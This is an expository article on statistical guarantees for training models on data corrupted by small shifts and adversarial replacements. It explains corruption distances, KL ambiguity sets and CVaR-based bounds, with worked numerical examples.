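# Out-of-sample guarantees for learning from adversarially corrupted data

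## What is promised, and the ideas it rests on

An out-of-sample guarantee for learning from corrupted data is a number computed from the corrupted training data, together with a proof that a model's average loss on fresh data has at most a small, stated probability of exceeding that number. The corruption may come from an attacker who plants false records, or from poor sensors and careless labelling, and researchers cover both cases by assuming the worst. The subject is part of machine learning and statistics, and it draws on three fields. Robust statistics studies estimates that stay reliable when some of the data are bad. Large deviations theory studies how fast the probability of a misleading sample falls as the sample grows. In distributionally robust optimisation, a decision-maker prepares for the worst probability distribution in a set of plausible ones.

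### The learning problem

A model has adjustable parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network or the coefficients of a regression. A data point z usually pairs an input with its correct answer, such as an email with the label "spam". The loss ℓ(θ, z) measures how badly the model with parameters θ does at z. The loss must have a ceiling. Without one, if an adversary has hidden even 1 percent of the original data, no finite number would be a safe forecast, because the hidden points could have had arbitrarily large losses.

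Uncorrupted data come from the clean distribution P. The model is judged by its expected loss L(θ), the average of ℓ(θ, z) when z is drawn from P. A learner can't compute L(θ) because P is unknown. It can compute the empirical loss, which is the average loss on its n data points, and ordinary training looks for the θ that minimizes it.

That smallest average is too optimistic a forecast. Take a fair coin and two models, "always heads" and "always tails", with loss 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Each model has an expected loss of 0.5. But a learner who sees three flips and picks the majority side has an average training loss of 0.25, because the loss is 0 when all three flips agree, which happens a quarter of the time, and one-third otherwise.

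The same thing happens in general, and *Certified Robust Neural Networks* (Bennouna, Lucas and Van Parys, 2023) gives a short proof using two independent samples, A and B, with one model trained on each. Model B was not trained on sample A, so its expected average loss there equals its expected true loss. Model A has the lowest average loss on sample A of all possible models, so its loss there is no higher than model B's. Because the two samples are interchangeable, both models have the same expected true loss, so the expected training loss is no larger than the expected true loss.

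Fixing the model in advance removes this bias, but the true cost can still exceed the predicted one. Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017), in *From Data to Decisions*, call the probability of this "out-of-sample disappointment". In one of their examples, the prediction is the sample average, and the disappointment tends to one-half because the average is about as likely to fall below the true cost as above it. More data reduce the size of the shortfall but not how often it occurs.

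### Sampling, shifts and replacements

Sampling error arises even without tampering. The clean sample consists of n independent draws from P before any corruption, and its empirical distribution, Q-hat, puts weight 1/n on each draw. For a fixed model whose loss has standard deviation σ, the average loss over the clean sample typically differs from the expected loss by about σ/√n. With σ = 0.3, that is 0.03 for 100 points and 0.003 for 10,000.

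The learner sees only the observed sample, with empirical distribution P-hat, and never the clean one. Every point in the observed sample may have undergone a small shift. The noise set N contains the allowed shifts, for example all those of length at most ε. Such shifts can occur without an adversary, as with blur in photographs or street noise behind recorded speech. An adversary may also have replaced some points with anything at all, which is called poisoning (or "misspecification" in some papers). The corruption budget α is the largest fraction of points that may be replaced. Even a small amount of corruption can do real harm. Bennouna and colleagues cite work from 2008 in which changing 1 percent of the labels on emails was enough to fool commercial spam filters.

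Only the first of these errors shrinks as n grows. Each new data point has its own shift, and an adversary who can replace 2 percent of the data can replace 2 points out of 100 or 200 out of 10,000. If the model had loss 1 on those points and the adversary swaps them for points with loss 0, the average loss drops by 0.02 at any sample size. With σ = 0.3, that drop is smaller than the typical sampling error at 100 points but nearly seven times the typical sampling error at 10,000.

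Dealing with the errors one at a time is not enough, because they interact. Adversarial training, the standard defence against small shifts, replaces the loss at each training point with the largest loss that any allowed shift could cause there, and minimises the average of those. It makes no allowance for sampling error. Bennouna and colleagues show that the gap between test and training loss under adversarial training equals the gap for ordinary training on the worst-shifted data, plus a term that is never negative. This term reflects how far the model has adapted to the particular shifts added to its own training sample. Their proof assumes a saddle point, where neither the model nor the adversary could do better by changing alone. Convex losses satisfy this, but neural networks may do so only approximately, so for deep learning the theorem offers more of an explanation than a proof. Rice,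 Wong and Kolter had already documented the overfitting itself in experiments in 2020.

### The form of the guarantee

Write B(θ) for a forecast of the loss computed from the observed sample. The guarantee has this form:

Pr( B(θ) ≥ L(θ) for every θ ) ≥ 1 − exp(−rn + c)

This means that the forecast is at least the true expected loss for all models at once, except with a probability that shrinks exponentially in the number of samples. The user chooses the rate r, and c is a constant that does not grow with n. The probability is over the random draw of the training data.

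The guarantee is uniform, meaning that it holds for every θ simultaneously. Training requires this because a guarantee for one model fixed beforehand would not cover the model that training selects. In the coin example, each model's average was unbiased on its own, and the problem came from choosing between the models after seeing the flips.

Van Parys and colleagues distinguish asymptotic guarantees from stronger, finite-sample ones. An asymptotic guarantee fixes only the rate r at which the failure probability eventually decays. A finite-sample guarantee gives a known bound for each sample size n, so one can work out how many samples are enough. To bring the failure probability down to β, n must be at least (c + log(1/β))/r, where c is a constant in the bound. With r = 0.01 and β = 0.001, that means 691 samples if c is 0 and 2,691 if c is 20, so an auditor who knows r but not c knows rather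 little about any particular data set.

An infinite forecast B(θ) satisfies the inequality for every model and every data set, and so does a forecast equal to the upper bound on the loss. A useful bound must also be small, and much of the theory concerns how small it can be. Van Parys and colleagues pose this as the optimisation problem of finding the lowest forecast whose disappointment decays at rate r or faster for every P.

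"Safe" here means only that the expected loss is no worse than predicted, and a prediction of 0.6 can be as valid as one of 0.06. A low expected loss doesn't imply good behaviour on every input. A model with loss 1 on one input in a thousand and loss 0 on the rest has an expected loss of 0.001, but it fails every time it receives one of those inputs. Someone who needs protection against rare disasters has to account for them in the loss function or look for another kind of guarantee.

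### Ambiguity sets, divergence and couplings

The forecast B(θ) is usually built from an ambiguity set, the set of distributions regarded as possible given the data. It is the largest expected loss that the model would have under any distribution in the set, so it is at least L(θ) if P is in the set. Whether P is in the set does not depend on θ, so the same event gives this bound for every model at once, which makes the guarantee uniform. The challenge is to make the set large enough to contain P but no larger.

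For sampling error the natural yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how improbable it is that samples from one distribution look like another. For distributions with finitely many outcomes, where Q gives outcome i the probability q_i and P gives it p_i,

KL(Q‖P) = Σ q_i log(q_i / p_i)

Suppose a model is either right or wrong on each point, and it is wrong on 10 percent of a clean sample of n points. The divergence between this error rate and a true rate of 20 percent is 0.1 log(0.1/0.2) + 0.9 log(0.9/0.8), or about 0.037. If the true rate is 20 percent, the probability of seeing 10 percent or fewer errors is at most exp(−0.037n), which is about 2.5 percent for 100 points and less than one in a quadrillion for 1,000.

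The ambiguity set contains every distribution whose divergence from the sample is at most r, and the forecast is the highest error rate among them. In the example, r = 0.037 gives a forecast of 20 percent, and r = 0.01 gives 14.8 percent. The lower forecast comes with less confidence. Its failure probability is at most exp(−0.01n), which is 37 percent for 100 points, too high to be useful, but about 1 in 22,000 for 1,000 points.

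KL divergence is not symmetric, so the order of its arguments matters. If the sample contains no errors and is the first argument, r = 0.05 still admits error rates up to 4.9 percent. Reversing the order gives every positive error rate infinite divergence, so the forecast is zero. Van Parys and colleagues note that much of the earlier literature used the reversed order and so left out distributions that could well have produced the data.

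KL divergence cannot handle small shifts, because it ignores how far apart two outcomes are. If every 2 in a data set becomes 2.1, the divergence between the old data and the new is infinite. A coupling allows data sets to be compared point by point. It is a joint distribution that pairs the points of one data set with the points of the other, using the full weight of both. For example, suppose the clean sample is 2, 4, 6 and 8, the observed sample is 2.1, 3.9, 6.1 and 50, and shifts of up to 0.2 in either direction are allowed. Pairing the points in order leaves one pair in four too far apart for a shift to explain, and any other pairing leaves at least as many. The corruption distance LP_N is the smallest fraction that any coupling leaves out of range, here one-quarter.

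### The main result in outline

Random drawing from P produces the clean sample, and corruption turns it into the observed sample. The holistic robust (HR) loss is defined by reversing these steps, using two sets of distributions. The first set contains every distribution within corruption distance α of the observed sample, since any of these could have been the clean sample. The second contains every distribution within KL divergence r of a member of the first, since any of these could have generated that member. The HR loss is the model's largest expected loss over the second set.

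The main theorem, informally, is that the HR loss is at least the true expected loss for all models at once, except with probability exp(−rn + constant). The guarantee holds when the adversary replaces less than a fraction α of the points and the shifts stay strictly inside N. The constant depends on the size of the space of possible data points and on how much room α and N leave beyond the actual corruption. It does not depend on the number of model parameters, which matters for neural networks because they often have far more weights than training points. But the constant can be enormous for high-dimensional data such as images.

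The theorem has two versions, which differ in where the small shifts occur. Bennouna and Van Parys, who introduced the combined ambiguity set in 2022, apply the shifts to the training data. Bennouna and colleagues apply them to the test data, as in the usual attacks on image classifiers, and keep the poisoning in the training set. The bound has the same form in both versions.

### Where the ideas came from

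The probabilistic half goes back to Sanov (1957), *On the probability of large deviations of random magnitudes*. Its theorem shows that the probability of a sample looking unlike its source shrinks exponentially as the sample grows, at a rate given by KL divergence. A year later Herbert Scarf studied how much stock to order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, say that this study is commonly credited with starting the field. For decades most ambiguity sets were defined by such moments. Very different distributions can share the same mean and variance, so these sets contained many distributions that ample data would have ruled out. In the 2010s researchers turned to sets of distributions close to the observed sample, with KL divergence as one possible measure of closeness.

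The study of corruption began separately. In 1964 Peter Huber proposed a contamination model in which each observation usually comes from the true distribution but has a small chance of coming from an arbitrary one. In later, harsher models, an adversary can look at the sample before choosing which points to replace. The HR guarantee allows for such an adversary. The classical remedy for corruption is to find the outliers and reduce their influence, which requires some assumption about what clean data look like. The HR guarantee makes almost no such assumption, so it does not use this remedy. Kuhn and colleagues observe that many estimators from robust statistics amount to optimising for the best distribution in an ambiguity set, whereas distributionally robust optimisation optimises for the worst.

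For clean data with finitely many possible outcomes, Van Parys and colleagues showed that the lowest valid forecast is unique and equals the worst case over a KL ball of radius r around the sample. They derived this worst-case form rather than assuming it, since they allowed any continuous function of the empirical distribution as a candidate. *Efficient Data-Driven Optimization with Noisy Data* (2021) addressed the standard criticism that KL-based decisions can be fragile when training data and later data differ. It derived efficient forecasts for noisy observations and linked them to optimal transport, the theory of moving one distribution onto another at least cost. The 2022 combination added poisoning to noise and sampling error, with a separate parameter for each. Research on both components continues in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025)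 and *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences* (2026).

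## Describing the corruption and what it can cost

Suppose for now that the sample is large enough to make sampling error negligible. The empirical distribution of the clean sample, Q-hat, then equals the clean distribution P, and any difference between P and the observed sample is due to corruption. The remaining task is to find which clean distributions could have produced the observed data, and the model's largest expected loss under any of them.

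### Small shifts are free and all others cost the same

The corruption distance LP_N has this formal definition:

LP_N(P-hat, Q) = inf over γ of γ(z − z′ ∉ N)

Here Q is a candidate clean distribution, γ ranges over the couplings of P-hat and Q, z is an observed point, and z′ is the clean point that γ pairs with it. The right side measures the fraction of pairs whose difference is not an allowed shift, and "inf" means the lowest value that couplings can reach or approach.

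One can read a coupling as a plan for moving the observed data back to Q. Moving a point by a shift in N has zero transport cost, and any other move has a cost of one per unit of mass, however far the point moves. In the earlier four-point example, where an 8 became 50, the distance would still have been one-quarter if the 8 had become 8.3. This cost function suits this kind of corruption because an adversary who can overwrite a record can write anything in it, so the size of the change doesn't affect how much of the budget α it uses.

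More familiar transport distances depend on how far mass moves. The type-1 Wasserstein distance, for example, is the average distance that mass must travel. If 2 percent of the points may have moved across a data space 10 units wide, this average can reach 0.2. But a ball of radius 0.2 also contains distributions in which every point has moved by 0.2, or a tenth of the points have moved by 2. With LP_N, the user can set the two kinds of corruption separately.

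The noise set N need not be symmetric. If a scale reads up to 0.2 kg too heavy and never too light, N runs from 0 to 0.2, so a reading of 5.0 kg could come from a true weight of 4.8 kg but not 5.1 kg. N also need not cover every part of a data point. In classification, N can allow the input to shift while holding the label fixed, and a flipped label then counts as a replacement. Bennouna and colleagues apply the same division between small shifts and replacements to neural networks, and call the small shifts "evasion".

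Despite its name, LP_N is not a true distance, because small shifts add up. If shifts of up to 0.2 are allowed, a data set of all 2s is at distance zero from one of all 2.2s, which is at distance zero from one of all 2.4s, but the distance from the 2s to the 2.4s is one. If data have been corrupted twice, say by a noisy sensor and then by careless transcription, N must contain every sum of a shift from the first round and a shift from the second, and α must be at least the sum of the two replacement fractions.

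### Which clean distributions are possible

Bennouna and Van Parys assume that each observed point is either a clean point plus a shift in N or an arbitrary replacement, and that less than a fraction α of the points are replaced. The shifts, the choice of which points to replace and the replacement values can all depend on the clean data and on one another. They prove in Theorem 2.1 that the clean distributions that could have produced the observed distribution P-hat are exactly those Q with LP_N(P-hat, Q) < α.

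The first half of the proof shows that the true clean distribution is always in this set. It uses the coupling that pairs each clean point with the observed point it became. Only replaced points can be out of range, so this coupling leaves less than α of the mass out of range. The best coupling leaves no more, and may leave much less. For example, an adversary who swaps the contents of two records alters both without changing the distribution, so LP_N is zero.

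For the other half, take any Q at a distance below α. Some coupling of P-hat and Q then pairs observed and clean points so that less than α of the mass has a difference outside N. An adversary can draw a clean point from Q and use the coupling to draw an observed partner for it. If the difference between them is in N, the adversary adds it as noise. Otherwise, the adversary replaces the clean point with its partner. This procedure follows the rules and produces exactly the observed distribution, so the data cannot rule out Q.

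This set is therefore exactly as large as the ambiguity set needs to be. When α is positive, the bound is the same whether the set requires a distance below α or also allows a distance of exactly α, because the largest expected loss changes continuously with α.

### Three known measures as special cases

Volker Strassen showed in 1965 that coupling distances of this kind can also be expressed by comparing the probabilities of events. His result links LP_N to three standard measures, and Kuhn and colleagues prove all three links.

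If N contains only the zero shift, any nonzero shift counts in full, and LP_N becomes the total variation distance. That distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event.

If α is zero and N is a ball of radius ε, no point can have been replaced, but every point may have moved by up to ε. The set of possible clean distributions, now with a distance of exactly zero allowed, is a ball in the type-infinity Wasserstein distance. This distance depends only on the longest move in the transport plan, not on how much mass moves that far.

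If N is a ball of radius ε and α = ε, the set is a ball in the Lévy–Prokhorov metric, from which LP_N takes its name. Two distributions are within ε of each other under this metric if, for every set A, the probability of A under one is at most ε more than the probability that a draw from the other lands within ε of A. The metric is a standard tool for studying the convergence of distributions, but it describes corruption awkwardly because ε is both a length and a fraction. Switching from metres to centimetres changes a shift of 0.02 to a shift of 2, but does not change the fraction of the data that is corrupted. Later work using the set keeps the two parameters separate. *When Environments Shift* (2026), a paper on safe planning in changed surroundings, uses one parameter to limit local shifts and another to limit the fraction of mass that may go anywhere.

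### The largest loss the data allow

The bound uses two quantities computed from the loss. The inflated loss at an observed point z is the largest loss at any clean point from which an allowed shift could have produced z:

ℓ_N(θ, z) = max of ℓ(θ, z − n) over the shifts n in N for which z − n is a possible data point

The minus sign is there because the learner is undoing the shift. The worst-case loss M(θ) is the model's largest loss at any possible data point, however far that point is from the data.

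The bound also uses the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a measure from finance. Here it means the average of the losses after leaving out the lowest fraction α of them, or in other words the average over the worst 1 − α. If the cut falls in the middle of a data point's weight, only part of that weight counts. The formula below handles such cases automatically, with X standing for the loss:

CVaR = min over b of b + E[max(X − b, 0)] / (1 − α)

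The minimum occurs where b is the cut-off between the lowest fraction α and the rest.

Theorem 2.4 of Bennouna and Van Parys then gives the largest expected loss under any distribution within corruption distance α of the observed data:

corruption bound = (1 − α) × CVaR of the inflated loss + α × M(θ)

The bound is the average loss after replacing the lowest fraction α of the observed points' inflated losses with the worst-case loss. Suppose ten points have inflated losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5, the worst-case loss is 1, and α is 0.2. The average inflated loss is 0.30, and replacing the two losses of 0.1 with 1s raises it to 0.48. The formula gives the same result, since the CVaR is the average of the other eight losses, 0.35, and 0.8 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.48. With α = 0.25, half the weight of the third point is also replaced, and the bound is 0.52.

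To derive the formula, suppose a candidate clean distribution has a coupling that leaves a fraction α′ ≤ α of the mass out of range. The loss at the clean point is at most M(θ) for an out-of-range pair, and at most the inflated loss at the observed point for an in-range pair. The in-range pairs make up 1 − α′ of the mass, and their total is greatest if they are the points with the highest inflated losses. So the expected loss is at most the formula's value with α′ in place of α. That value can't decrease as α′ grows, because M(θ) replaces more of the inflated losses and is at least as large as each of them. Moving the fraction α of points with the lowest inflated losses to a point where the loss is M(θ), and each of the others to its worst clean counterpart, reaches the bound.

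Kuhn and colleagues derive the formula differently, for the Lévy–Prokhorov metric. They assume a closed and bounded data space and a loss regular enough to attain its maximum there. Their proof at one point uses a triangle inequality that this kind of cost does not satisfy, but coupling the two distributions directly repairs that step. The derivation charges the adversary a price λ for each unit of mass moved out of range. At each point the adversary can either settle for the inflated loss or pay λ to get M(θ), which gives

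corruption bound = min over λ ≥ 0 of λα + average of max(ℓ_N(θ, z), M(θ) − λ)

In the ten-point example with α = 0.2, the expression reaches its minimum at λ = 0.9, where it equals 0.18 + 0.30 = 0.48. Every other λ gives a looser but still valid bound, such as 0.6 at λ = 0.5. An auditor can therefore confirm that a reported bound is valid by evaluating the expression at the λ supplied with it, without repeating the minimisation.

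Authors define the index in CVaR differently. Kuhn and colleagues use it for the fraction of losses that enter the average, as does *Consistency of Distributionally Robust Risk- and Chance-Constrained Optimization under Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2020). In the formula here, α is the fraction left out of the average. The two definitions can give very different answers, as the next example shows.

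### A classifier with 5 percent observed errors

For example, a fixed classifier might make 50 errors on 1,000 observed samples, where the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The adversary may have replaced up to 2 percent of the samples. There is no noise, so the inflated loss equals the ordinary loss.

Removing the lowest 2 percent of losses drops 20 correctly classified points and leaves 50 errors among 980, so the CVaR is 5.1 percent. Multiplying by 0.98 gives 5 percent again, and the second term adds 0.02 × 1, so the corruption bound is 7 percent. Mistaking the CVaR for the average over the worst 2 percent would give a value of 1, since all of those points are errors, and a useless bound of 100 percent.

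The calculation works backwards from the observed data to what the clean data could have been. In the scenario it considers, the classifier was wrong on 70 clean samples, and the adversary replaced 20 of those with samples the classifier gets right. In general, an adversary does the most damage to a forecast by replacing high-loss samples with low-loss ones, so a learner working backwards suspects the low-loss points. Kuhn and colleagues at one point describe the worst distribution as the result of moving high-loss outcomes to the maximum, but the proof that follows moves low-loss outcomes, which is correct. In the ten-point example, raising the two losses of 0.5 to 1 would give an average of only 0.40, well short of 0.48.

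Now suppose the data are also noisy, and 30 of the 950 correctly classified points lie close enough to the classifier's decision boundary that an allowed shift could have moved them across it from the wrong side. The inflated error rate is then 8 percent and the corruption bound 10 percent. The 20 suspected replacements all come from the 920 points that are safe from shifts, because a point near the boundary already counts as an error and replacing it would not add another. If every correctly classified point were near the boundary, the inflated error rate would be 100 percent and replacements could not raise it.

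When errors are counted and there is no noise, the corruption bound adds the same 2 percentage points to every classifier, as long as each one gets at least 2 percent of the samples right and could be wrong on some possible data point. The classifier with the fewest observed errors therefore also has the lowest bound, so training against the bound picks the same classifier and changes only the forecast of its error. With graded losses, the bound can change which model is best. Suppose model A has a loss of 0.30 on every point, while model B has a loss of 0 on half of the points and 0.58 on the other half. B has the lower average, 0.29, but with α = 0.2 and a worst-case loss of 1, the bound is 0.44 for A and 0.49 for B. B's bound is higher because its low average depends on points with zero loss, which are the points an adversary would have planted.

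### Why no smaller bound is valid

The 7 percent figure assumes, perhaps pessimistically, that the adversary used the entire budget in the most harmful way, because the data can't rule this out. The same 1,000 records could result from no tampering and a true error rate of 5 percent, or from a true rate of 7 percent and an adversary who hid 20 errors. Any forecast computed from the records would be the same in both cases, so a forecast of 6.5 percent would be correct in the first case but too low in the second.

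Theorem 2.3 of Bennouna and Van Parys generalises this argument to any rule that turns observed data into a forecast and is valid for every clean distribution and every permitted adversary. By Theorem 2.1, each distribution in the ambiguity set could have produced the data, so the forecast must be at least the largest expected loss over the set, which is the corruption bound.

The theorem covers rules that use only the observed data, α and N. More information may allow a smaller bound. If an auditor checked the 1,000 records against their originals and established that at most 10 could be replacements, α would fall to 1 percent and the bound to 6 percent. Assumptions about the clean distribution may also reduce the bound, because they shrink the set of possible distributions.

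The bound is only an upper limit on the loss. The forecast of 7 percent is exact if the adversary hid 20 errors. But the adversary may instead have made the classifier look worse than it is, by replacing 20 correct cases with errors. The true rate is then 3 percent, and the forecast exceeds it by twice the budget, which is the largest possible overestimate.

### More data, and losses without a ceiling

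With a million samples and 50,000 observed errors, the corruption bound is still 7 percent, because the number of points the adversary may replace grows with the sample. Even if we knew the observed distribution exactly, we could only determine the clean distribution to within a distance of α. Only a smaller α or a lower worst-case loss can reduce the corruption term.

The maximum loss can matter as much as α. A common loss for classifiers is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, which grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. If the designers prevent the model from giving any answer a probability below one in a thousand, the maximum loss is about 6.9, and an α of 2 percent adds 0.14 to the bound. With a floor of one in a million, it adds 0.28, which is more than the average observed loss of a model that averages 0.2.

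If the loss has no ceiling, the bound is infinite for every θ, so it can't help in choosing between models. Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt (2019) describe the same problem for total variation balls in *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics*. They note that researchers have avoided it in ways such as using bounded losses or replacing total variation with a measure that admits only milder changes.

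Substituting the worst loss in the data for the worst possible loss is safe only if there is independent reason to believe that no clean point has a loss above the observed maximum. Kuhn and colleagues describe a restricted version of the total variation ball that makes this substitution, because it admits only distributions that put all their weight on observed points. In the ten-point example, the bound would drop from 0.48 to 0.38. But an adversary hiding bad cases would start with the worst ones, which would then be missing from the data. If the two hidden points had losses of 0.9, the true average would be 0.46, above the lowered bound.

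Forecasting an average requires a ceiling because a tiny fraction of extreme values can push the average up without limit. A quantile is less vulnerable. *Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses the same kind of ambiguity set to bound quantiles of a score that measures how unusual a data point is. If up to 2 percent of the scores may have been replaced and the rest may have shifted by up to ε, the clean 90 percent quantile is at most the observed 92 percent quantile plus ε. This bound is finite even if the scores have no upper limit.

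### Suspicious points gain influence

The corruption bound keeps the points with the highest losses at full weight and replaces the lowest losses with the worst-case loss. This is nearly the opposite of the classical remedy for outliers.

Suppose observations can range from 0 to 100, and we estimate a typical value by choosing θ to minimise the expected squared error. Of 100 observations, 98 equal 10 and two equal 100. α is 2 percent and there is no noise. The ordinary average is 11.8, and discarding the two outliers gives 10. Minimising the corruption bound gives 13.6, which is closer to the outliers than the ordinary average is.

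The value 13.6 makes sense if the two outliers are genuine and the adversary has hidden two more like them. The clean data would then contain 96 values of 10 and four of 100, which average 13.6. The expected squared error would be 311 at θ = 13.6 and 324 at θ = 10. If instead the adversary planted both outliers and every clean value is 10, the errors are 13 and 0. Choosing the cautious estimate of 13.6 over 10 therefore lowers the error by 13 in the first case and raises it by 13 in the second. A forecast of the error can be off by much more. Someone who discards the outliers and reports the average error on the remaining points will forecast 0, when the true figure could be 324.

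Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* that distributionally robust optimisation is pessimistic because the shift comes after the decision. Robust statistics is optimistic because the contamination comes before the decision, so the statistician can hope to undo the damage. By this account, poisoned training data belong to robust statistics. But the optimistic approach aims at a good estimate, whereas a safe forecast needs an upper bound. In the classifier example, the most favourable clean distribution has an error rate of 3 percent, and a learner who reported that figure could understate the true error rate by 4 points.

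Zhu and colleagues object that the worst distribution in a total variation ball typically makes outliers even more extreme, which defeats the purpose of resisting corruption. They attribute this to the ball containing every kind of distribution. Without some restriction on the clean distribution, the learner cannot tell a rare, high-loss case from a planted one. If the learner knows that the clean distribution belongs to a restricted family, such as distributions with limited variance, optimizing for the worst case over that family does resist outliers, and with unlimited data no other estimator has better worst-case performance.

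A learner can take different attitudes to training and forecasting. The corruption bound holds for every θ at once, so it also covers a model trained by a method that discards outliers. The learner only has to compute the bound on the full observed sample, including the outliers. For the estimate of 10 in the example, the bound is 324, which is a safe forecast for a model that ignored both suspicious points.

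## Bounding the error from sampling

The corruption bound assumes that the clean sample matches the clean distribution P exactly. Suppose instead that the data are uncorrupted. The observed and clean samples are then the same, but their empirical distribution Q-hat differs from P by chance. The aim is a forecast that falls below the true expected loss with probability of only about exp(−rn).

### One classifier, chosen in advance

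Take a classifier that someone chose before drawing the data. Let p be its true error rate and X its number of errors on n clean samples. If q is an error rate below p, Chernoff's inequality limits the probability of a sample that looks at least as good as q:

Pr(X ≤ qn) ≤ exp(−n KL(q‖p)), where KL(q‖p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The proof uses the quantity exp(−tX) for some t > 0, which is large when errors are few. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with mean μ reaches a level a with probability at most μ/a. Since the draws are independent, the mean of exp(−tX) is a product of n equal factors, and so

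Pr(X ≤ qn) ≤ [exp(tq) × (1 − p + p exp(−t))]^n

This holds for every t > 0, so we can choose the t that minimizes the right side. That t satisfies exp(−t) = q(1 − p)/(p(1 − q)), and the bracket then equals exp(−KL(q‖p)).

As before, the forecast is the largest error rate within divergence r of the observed one. It is too low only if the observed rate is below p and its divergence from p exceeds r. The divergence grows as the observed rate falls further below p, so this happens only when the observed rate is below the point where the divergence equals r. By Chernoff's inequality, the probability of that is at most exp(−rn).

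For the classifier with 50 errors on 1,000 samples, setting r = 0.01 gives a forecast of 8.7 percent and a failure probability of at most exp(−10), or about 0.000045. The inequality is somewhat loose. If the true error rate were 8.7 percent, the exact probability of 50 or fewer errors would be about six in a million. An exact binomial calculation would lower the forecast to 8.2 percent at the same failure probability, but it works only for counts of errors. Chernoff's argument extends to whole distributions.

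A simpler method adds a fixed margin to the observed error rate. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any loss between 0 and 1, gives a margin of √(r/2). For r = 0.01 the margin is 7.1 percentage points, so the forecast would be 12.1 percent. When the observed error rate is 50 percent, the two methods agree to within a tenth of a percentage point. At 5 percent the KL forecast is much lower, because a classifier that rarely errs has a less variable error count. Liu, Van Parys and Lam (2023), in *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization*, list this looseness as one weakness of fixed margins. Another is that a margin covering all models at once depends on the complexity of the model class, which can be hard to estimate and may be infinite.

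### All models at once, for finitely many outcomes

We can cover every model by bounding the probability that Q-hat as a whole is far from P. Suppose a data point can take only k values. The empirical distribution of n samples then depends on k counts, each between 0 and n, so there are at most (n + 1)^k possible empirical distributions. Information theorists call these "types", and the method of types bounds the probability of each one and adds up the bounds.

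Let Q be one of these types, and let H(Q) = −Σ q_i log q_i be its entropy. Any particular sequence of n samples with the proportions in Q has probability exp(−n[H(Q) + KL(Q‖P)]). There are at most exp(nH(Q)) such sequences. If Q were the true distribution, each would have probability exp(−nH(Q)), and their probabilities could not add up to more than 1. Multiplying the two gives a probability of at most exp(−n KL(Q‖P)) for the type. Adding over all types with divergence above r gives

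Pr(KL(Q-hat‖P) > r) ≤ (n + 1)^k exp(−rn)

This is a finite-sample version of Sanov's theorem. When the event on the left does not occur, P is in the KL ball around Q-hat. The KL forecast is the largest expected loss over that ball, so for every θ it is at least the expected loss under P.

The bound includes the factor (n + 1)^k so that it holds for all models at once. With r = 0.01, reducing the failure probability to 0.001 takes 691 samples for one classifier chosen in advance, but about 9,900 for all models when there are ten possible outcomes. The exponential rate is still r because the factor grows only as a power of n.

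Sanov's theorem also explains the order of the arguments. For a set of possible empirical distributions, the probability that the sample falls in the set decays at a rate equal to the smallest KL(Q‖P) among its members Q. The sample's distribution therefore comes first, and P, which generated the sample, comes second. Liu and colleagues calculate that a ball defined with the arguments reversed would need an infinite radius to achieve rate r for every P, so it would contain every distribution.

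With the correct order, the KL ball can put some probability on outcomes that are missing from the sample, but never more than 1 − exp(−r), which is about 1 percent for r = 0.01. The forecast therefore allows for failures that have not happened yet. Some versions of KL-based optimisation consider only reweightings of the observed points, so their forecasts can never exceed the highest observed loss. Liu and colleagues prove that no forecast with this limit has an exponential guarantee valid for every P. For example, a failure with a probability of one in a million is absent from 100,000 samples about 90 percent of the time, and a forecast based only on observed losses would then be zero. Rarer failures typically take even more samples to appear, so no single exponential rate holds for every P.

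### Why a lower forecast would fail more often

Suppose we forecast 8 percent, instead of 8.7, whenever the observed error rate is close to 5 percent. If the true rate is 8.5 percent, each of these forecasts is too low. The divergence between 5 and 8.5 percent is 0.0091. Chernoff's inequality is accurate apart from factors that change more slowly than exponentially, so samples with about 5 percent errors occur with probability of roughly exp(−0.0091n). This decays more slowly than the guaranteed exp(−0.01n).

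The general proof by Van Parys and colleagues that the KL forecast is the lowest possible at rate r works the same way. If a rule's forecast for some sample is below the KL forecast, some distribution in the KL ball has an expected loss above the rule's forecast. Moving that distribution slightly towards the sample brings its divergence strictly below r while keeping its expected loss above the rule's forecast. If the resulting distribution is the true one, samples close to the original sample are too likely for the rule to have rate r. Liu and colleagues show that the KL ball is also the smallest closed, convex ambiguity set that achieves rate r for every continuous loss.

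These results concern only the exponential rate, so they do not rule out the exact binomial forecast. That forecast is 8.2 percent at 1,000 samples and approaches 8.7 percent as n grows, if r stays at 0.01.

### Where continuous data break the argument

Many data sets contain measurements that can take any value in a range. If P is continuous in this way, each observed point has weight 1/n in Q-hat but probability zero under P, so KL(Q-hat‖P) is infinite. Bennouna and colleagues point out that the KL ball then contains P with probability zero for every r, however much data there is.

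The general form of Sanov's theorem does not help, because its upper bound applies to a set together with all its limit points. Here the set is all samples whose divergence from P is above r, which is every possible sample. Large samples converge to P, so P is a limit point, and since its divergence from itself is zero, the bound on the probability is 1.

Bennouna and Van Parys (2022) note in *Holistic Robust Data-Driven Decisions* that the forecast for one fixed model still exceeds the expected loss with high probability, even though the ball does not contain P. In the classifier example, the loss depends only on whether the classifier gets a data point right, so there are only two outcomes and Chernoff's inequality applies. When the forecast succeeds, the ball contains a stand-in for P, a distribution on finitely many points under which the classifier's error rate is at least as high as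 under P. But each model may need its own stand-in, and with infinitely many models there may be no sample for which the ball contains all of them.

Suppose 1,000 training points are drawn uniformly from the interval between 0 and 1, and a class of classifiers that can memorise them includes one that is right within a millionth of each point and wrong everywhere else. This classifier makes no training errors, so its KL forecast with r = 0.01 is 1 percent, but its true error rate is at least 99.8 percent. As in the coin example, the failure comes from choosing the model after seeing the data.

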